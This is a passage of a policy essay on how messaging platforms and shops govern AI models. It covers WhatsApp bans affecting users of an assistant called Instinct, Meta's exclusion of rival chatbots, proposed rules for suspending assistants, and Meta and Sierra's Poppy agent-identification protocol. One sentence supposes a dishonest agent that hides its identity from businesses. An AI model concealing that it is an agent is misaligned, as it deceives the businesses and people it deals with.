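Some of the bans may have been coincidences. Suppose 50,000 Instinct users are on WhatsApp and WhatsApp bans one account in 1,000 each month. About 50 of those users would lose their accounts every month even if Instinct had nothing to do with it, and the ones who had just signed up would suspect Instinct.

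WhatsApp's spam filters could also have mistaken the new conversations for abuse. In July, some people reported suspensions after receiving a message from ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp, the EU forced Meta to do it* (2026), which couldn't establish the cause. In August, WhatsApp locked a number of accounts in India and elsewhere for 24 hours while it reviewed them. Gulf News' *WhatsApp accounts under review* (2026) quoted a spokesperson admitting that "sometimes we get this wrong". Deliberate action against Instinct is also possible. WhatsApp could largely settle the question by comparing the ban rate among Instinct's users with the rate among similar people who don't use it.

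Whatever the cause, banning a user's whole account is a blunt way to deal with an assistant. The user can't open old chats or backups, and loses contact with family and colleagues as well as with the assistant. WhatsApp already has a milder penalty, which temporarily stops an account from starting new chats or creating groups. Blocking only the assistant's number would be more precise still.

### Should a platform hold an off switch?

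There are good safety reasons for a platform to have this power. The platform sees complaints that an assistant's provider may never receive, from people who never signed up for the assistant. It can notice when one person is getting messages from several companies' agents. It can also act when a provider is careless or can't be reached, as might happen if a small startup's assistant developed a serious fault in the middle of the night.

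A platform with its own assistant gains customers when it removes a rival. According to Notebookcheck, Meta justified its ban on rival assistants by citing the load that their many messages placed on WhatsApp. A limit on each assistant's messages would have dealt with that directly. Instead, Meta excluded the whole category, however well each company ran its assistant, and kept Meta AI. This looks much more like protection from competition than protection from abuse. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, told reporters that Meta had given "no convincing justification" (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

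Exclusion from WhatsApp also does more damage to small providers. Meta has argued that WhatsApp's business interface isn't a key way for chatbots to reach users, which is plausible for OpenAI because it has a popular app. Instinct has no app, so a ban would leave it with only SMS and phone calls.

Meta has since been on the other side of such a dispute. In October 2026, Amazon banned Muse from its shop, citing privacy and security risks and a lack of advance notice from Meta. Those concerns may well be genuine, since Meta's own employees found flaws in Muse. But Amazon, like any shop, also has reasons to keep customers on its own pages, where it chooses what they see.

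A platform should be able to suspend any assistant immediately when it has evidence of serious abuse. It should then have to give the provider its reasons, apply the same standard to its own assistant and accept an independent review within days. For changes that aren't urgent, it should give notice and let users take their conversations with them. These rules would let platforms act quickly in an emergency while making it much harder for them to use suspensions against competitors.

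### A protocol for identifying agents

Websites often can't tell whether a customer or her AI agent is using an account, because the agent signs in as her and clicks through the same pages. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. A shop that wants to stop a faulty agent may therefore have to block real customers too.

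Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service AI, proposed a solution in October 2026. Under their Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, an agent identifies itself to a business. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes how a visit would work:

1. The agent starts at the company's website, where it finds out what the company offers and how to connect.
2. It can begin as a guest, for example to ask whether a coat is in stock.
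3. If it needs the customer's account, she signs in on the company's page or uses a login she has already set up. She decides whether the agent can only read the account or also change it.
4. The company decides whether the agent uses its normal web pages, a programming interface or the company's own AI agent.

The protocol builds on OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. A customer or business could presumably cancel one agent's access without affecting anything else, which would be much better than changing a password or banning a customer. The partners are also considering limits on specific actions, so a shop might let agents track orders but not place them.

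Poppy can't make a dishonest agent identify itself, and cancelling an agent's access won't reverse an order it has already placed. In a demonstration, Muse got a mortgage preapproval from another company's agent within moments, so a customer might have little time to object. Identification also makes discrimination easier, because a shop that can recognize every agent can admit its partner's agents and refuse the rest. Instinct helped develop the protocol and OpenAI has joined as a design partner, which is encouraging, but an open standard doesn't oblige any business to accept their agents.

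When the partners announced the project, they had not yet published a first specification but planned to. As described, a visit starts on a company's website, and it isn't obvious how an ordinary phone call would fit. A dentist's receptionist who wants to stop one patient's agent from calling would still have to ask the patient or block the number.
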